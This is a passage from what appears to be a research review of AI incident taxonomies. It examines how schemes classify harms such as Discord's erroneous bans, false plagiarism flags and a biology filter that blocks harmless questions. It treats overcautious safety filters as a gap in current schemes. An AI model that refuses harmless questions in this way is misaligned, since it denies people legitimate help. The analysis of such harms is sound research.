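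How a researcher classifies Discord's bans depends on which account they read. The OECD monitor's entry points to the AI as the cause, while Discord's explanation points to the engineers whose code contained the bug. The repository team classified each risk as its source had presented it, and classifying risks this way reproduces the source's view of who was to blame.

Researchers also classify false accusations against students in different ways. Li and colleagues file them under "contested use", meaning that it is unclear whether someone used generative AI. This groups them with the problems of using AI to write, although a detector error may have caused them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* counts false positives from plagiarism detectors as technical failures.

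### Harm done by a safeguard

Bainbridge's work and that of Parasuraman and Riley can accommodate safeguards that cause harm, because alarms are among the machines they study. The newer schemes mostly treat safeguards as protections that were missing or defeated. Raji and colleagues have a category for missing safety features but none for safety features that cause harm. None of the repository's 24 subdomains is for such harm, and the repository lists "automated censorship" only among the acts of malicious users. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* treats safeguards as something attackers bypass or organisations fail to provide. It also treats them as a remedy, counting new classifiers that block problematic output among developers' corrective actions.

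Li and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. Their category "failure of safety guardrails" covers a safety feature that "either produces a new problem or simply fails", so Fable 5's biology filter would fit. They found 13 such incidents, or 2.6% of the total. However, the category includes both filters that let dangerous answers through and filters that block harmless questions, and tightening a filter would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The scheme also covers only generative AI, which excludes Robodebt and probably Discord's image matching. Li's team thinks guardrail problems may be under-reported, partly because companies don't have to disclose them.

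Database editors could record such harm without adopting a new scheme by adding two questions to each entry: whether the system was meant to prevent harm, and whether its operator had foreseen the effect. For Discord's bans, the answer would be yes to the first and no to the second, since the company expected some false matches but not the bug. For Fable 5's biology filter, both answers would be yes.
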